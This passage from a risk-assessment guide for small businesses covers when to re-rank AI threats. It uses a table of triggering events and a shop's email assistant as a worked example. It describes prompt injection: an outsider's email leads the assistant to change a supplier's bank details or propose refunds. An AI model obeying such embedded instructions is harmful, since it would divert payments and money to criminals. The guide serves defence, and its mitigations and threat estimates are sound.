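The draft is still usable as a checklist because the attacks it lists are still a threat. Its order deserves little weight because nobody seems to have revised it since 2023. NIST's catalogue is newer and describes the attacks more thoroughly. ETSI's standard also covers these systems if they use deep neural networks, and it provides requirements that an auditor can check. The people running the used-car site can't learn from any of these documents whether to worry more about extraction or evasion, so they have to make their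 own estimates.

### When to rank again

New editions matter less to a small organisation than changes to its own systems. Under the UK Code, developers and system operators should reassess the risks when they add or change a setting. Invicti notes that each new connection to a tool gives the model another source of text from outsiders.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A model gets a new tool, permission or spending limit | Rank again before switching it on |
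| New people can send it inputs | Reconsider who might attack and what they could reach |
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the test emails |
| The supplier changes its terms | Check whether it now trains on the customer's data |
| A model starts learning from a new source | Reconsider poisoning |
| Somebody reports an attack or a near miss | Replace the guesses with what happened |
| A new edition of a list appears | Look for risks that the organisation has not considered |

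Suppose the kitchenware shop wants its assistant to update suppliers' details in the accounts software. A stranger's email might then get the assistant to change a supplier's bank account number, so that the shop's next payments go to a criminal. If the manager puts the chance at 1 to 4 per cent a year and the loss at £30,000, the expected yearly loss is £300 to £1,200. This threat, which did not exist before the change, belongs in the upper tier. The manager could avoid it by giving the assistant read-only access to the accounts, but would then have to reassess the threat of disclosure, because the assistant could see more information than before.

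Near misses supply figures that the manager previously had to guess. The original estimate was 2 to 12 injected refunds a year. If staff reject nine in the first three months, the yearly rate is about 36, three times the top of that range. The manager should check that staff are still reading the customers' emails before they approve anything, and ask whether the assistant needs to propose refunds at all.

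Some changes happen without anyone at the shop making a decision. A supplier may switch on a new feature for every customer and announce it in an email that nobody reads. The manager should therefore open each system's settings once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed, and compare its permissions with those on the original list.
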